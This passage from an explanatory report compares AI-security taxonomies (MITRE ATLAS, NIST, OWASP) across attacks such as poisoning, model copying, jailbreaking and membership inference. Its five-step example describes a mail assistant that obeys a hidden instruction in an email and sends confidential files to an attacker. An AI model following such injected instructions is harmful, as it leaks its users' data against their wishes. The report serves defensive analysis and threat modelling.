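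### The attacker's steps in ATLAS

MITRE's scheme, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), adapts ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given point, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. The July 2026 release (MITRE's *ATLAS*, 2026) has 16 tactics. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, 14 come from ATT&CK, and MITRE created the other two, AI model access and AI attack staging, for AI.

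Suppose an attacker wants confidential files from a firm that uses a mail assistant. In ATLAS, the attack might go as follows:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker emails the firm's service address and checks the reply for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox.
2. AI attack staging: the attacker tests different wordings of a hidden instruction on a similar assistant.
3. Initial access: the attacker sends the firm an email containing the instruction that worked best.
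4. Collection: the assistant follows the instruction and gathers the files.
5. Exfiltration: the assistant sends them to the attacker.

NIST would call the whole sequence indirect prompt injection with a privacy objective. The ATLAS version is more useful for finding places to stop the attack. Even if the firm can't reliably detect the instruction, it could limit which files the assistant can open or where the assistant can send them. In an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns to ATLAS to identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

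Most MITRE tactics, such as reconnaissance, are steps toward a purpose rather than purposes in this report's sense. Exfiltration and impact (MITRE's term for disrupting or manipulating a system) come closest to NIST's objectives.

### Where ATLAS puts reverse engineering

Reverse engineering resembles reconnaissance in that the attacker wants to find out how a system works. MITRE describes reconnaissance as gathering information "actively or passively", but most of its examples are background research, such as reading a company's papers and blogs or searching app stores for products that contain AI.

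MITRE separates "active scanning" from this research because scanning involves direct interaction with the victim's system, which is essentially the contact test. The boundary is imperfect, because an attacker who downloads files from the victim's own server also contacts the victim's system. MITRE notes that a victim who hosts such files can get some information about who has accessed them.

Copying a model through queries comes later in the attack. The attacker first needs AI model access, which can range from using a product that contains the model to knowing all its internals. With access to an online model, the attacker can query it many times and train a surrogate on its answers. MITRE calls this technique "Train Proxy via Replication", and CyberDefenders places proxy training under AI attack staging.

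ATLAS also has the technique "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", which MITRE connects with distillation campaigns. The same queries can therefore belong to different techniques, depending on what the attacker does with the answers. A spammer might use them to train a surrogate for testing drafts, which is attack staging, or a rival might use them to train a competing product, which is theft. A provider that sees only the queries may be unable to tell these uses apart.

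An attacker can also build a surrogate without querying the target, by training it on public data or adapting a published model. MITRE lists this separately and notes that it lets attackers test their methods without interacting with the target.

### Six attacks under three classifications

The table below compares the Berkeley taxonomy's influence axis, NIST's objectives and the four passive–active tests. An asterisk marks a Berkeley or NIST placement made for this report. All the test results are also this report's judgements.

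| Attack | Berkeley influence | NIST objective | Interference test | Contact test | Input-choice test | Protocol test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a spam filter so that it junks genuine mail | Causative | Availability | Active | Active | Attacker learns nothing | Depends on the rules |
| Copying a model through chosen queries | Exploratory | Privacy | Passive | Active | Active | Depends on the rules |
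| Reading encrypted chatbot traffic | Exploratory* | Privacy* | Passive | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| Active membership inference in federated learning | Causative* | Privacy* | Active | Active | Active | Disputed |
| Indirect prompt injection | Exploratory* | Availability, integrity or privacy | Active | Active by email, passive by web page | Active if the attacker receives data | Depends on the rules |
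| Jailbreaking | Exploratory* | Misuse | Active | Active | Active | Depends on the rules |

"The rules" here are the provider's terms, such as a ban on bulk mail or on copying the model.

The three privacy attacks have different sets of results, so a developer can't tell whether an attack will appear in the service's logs just from knowing that the attacker wants private information. The developer can judge this better with the contact test.

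Traffic reading is hard to place in the NIST taxonomy. The eavesdropper breaches privacy but needs none of the four capabilities listed in the generative AI half. NIST also leaves attacks that resemble traditional hacking to other taxonomies, and one could argue that reading packet sizes is an attack on the network connection. But the attack also depends on how the model generates text.

Active membership inference is hard to classify for a different reason. Vassilev and colleagues list membership inference under privacy but say they focus on privacy attacks after deployment. In federated learning, the attacker changes the shared model during training, so the method resembles model poisoning. The term "causative" also fits poorly, because the Berkeley definition concerns changes to the training data, whereas this attacker sends altered parameters. Classifying the attack by whether it breaks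 the protocol doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers disagree about whether a participant who uploads such parameters is still following the protocol.

Like evasion, jailbreaking is active under the interference test because the attacker makes the service do something it is supposed to prevent.

### Do real attackers fit these categories?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues object that academic work on attacks describes an attacker who hardly exists. They argue that people who subvert machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to the defences researchers propose. They call for threat models, or descriptions of the expected attacker, that take the attacker's costs into account.

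Kathrin Grosse and colleagues compared research with practice in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), using a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that researchers often assume the attacker has information that would rarely be available in reality, but that the threat models for the six most studied kinds of attack could all apply to systems in use.

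This objection is strong against some experiments but weaker against the categories, because an attacker can poison a model without calculating anything. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and had to take it down in less than a day because users had corrupted it. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case in which someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which made VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, misclassify that family. Both incidents are clearly poisoning, and they were possible because the systems kept learning from material that strangers supplied.

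The objection is more serious when the categories leave attacks out. Someone who wants a company's model may find it easier to steal an employee's password than to send a billion queries. NIST's taxonomy excludes such attacks, although the report by Vassilev and colleagues recommends securing the whole system, including its software, networks and storage, and cites Apruzzese and colleagues on this point. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both publications. ATLAS includes stolen passwords and movement between machines alongside attacks on the model.

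ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. The lowest grade, "Feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Above it are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". The July 2026 grades partly support the critics:

| Technique | MITRE's grade |
|---|---|
| Using a ready-made model as a surrogate for the target | Feasible |
| Training a surrogate on the target's answers | Demonstrated |
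| Probing a victim's systems to find AI services | Realized |
| Compromising AI software, data or models before the victim obtains them | Realized |
| Using resellers to get access to AI services | Realized |

MITRE gives lower grades to the surrogate methods that researchers have studied for a decade than to scanning, supply-chain attacks and the use of resellers. The reseller entry covers distillation campaigns, for which MITRE cites Anthropic's accusations, so its grade may rest partly on claims that outsiders can't check.

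OWASP's ranking has a similar problem. If it had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, yet practitioners put it first. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to block injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or seldom gained much from it. Khodayari and colleagues' search of the web found very few attempts to steal data, but it could not cover private email, so it doesn't settle the question either.

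Practitioners' opinions and recorded incidents agree closely on sensitive information disclosure, the second entry. Misinformation is among the most common risks in the incident data but ranks only seventh. The list therefore reflects judgement as well as frequency, and is not a forecast of which attack a developer will face first.

Evidence of criminals using language models as tools is easier to find. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The users had applied AI to all 14 ATT&CK tactics. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify their activities, so they aren't a representative sample.

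Most of these activities presumably targeted other people's computers, so ATT&CK was a suitable scheme. Some users may have had to jailbreak Claude first, while others may have got help just by asking. NIST's misuse objective covers only the first group, because the second didn't bypass any restriction. A count of malicious users therefore overstates the number of attacks on the model, though it may be a better measure of the harm.

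Incident records are also biased towards attacks that somebody notices. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025 and 57 in the May 2026 release, but MITRE relies partly on people to submit them. A company will probably notice if its chatbot starts insulting customers, and it may notice millions of queries from a rival, but it can't detect someone recording its users' encrypted traffic on another network. A lack of reported cases is therefore much weaker evidence that passive attacks aren't happening than that active ones aren't.
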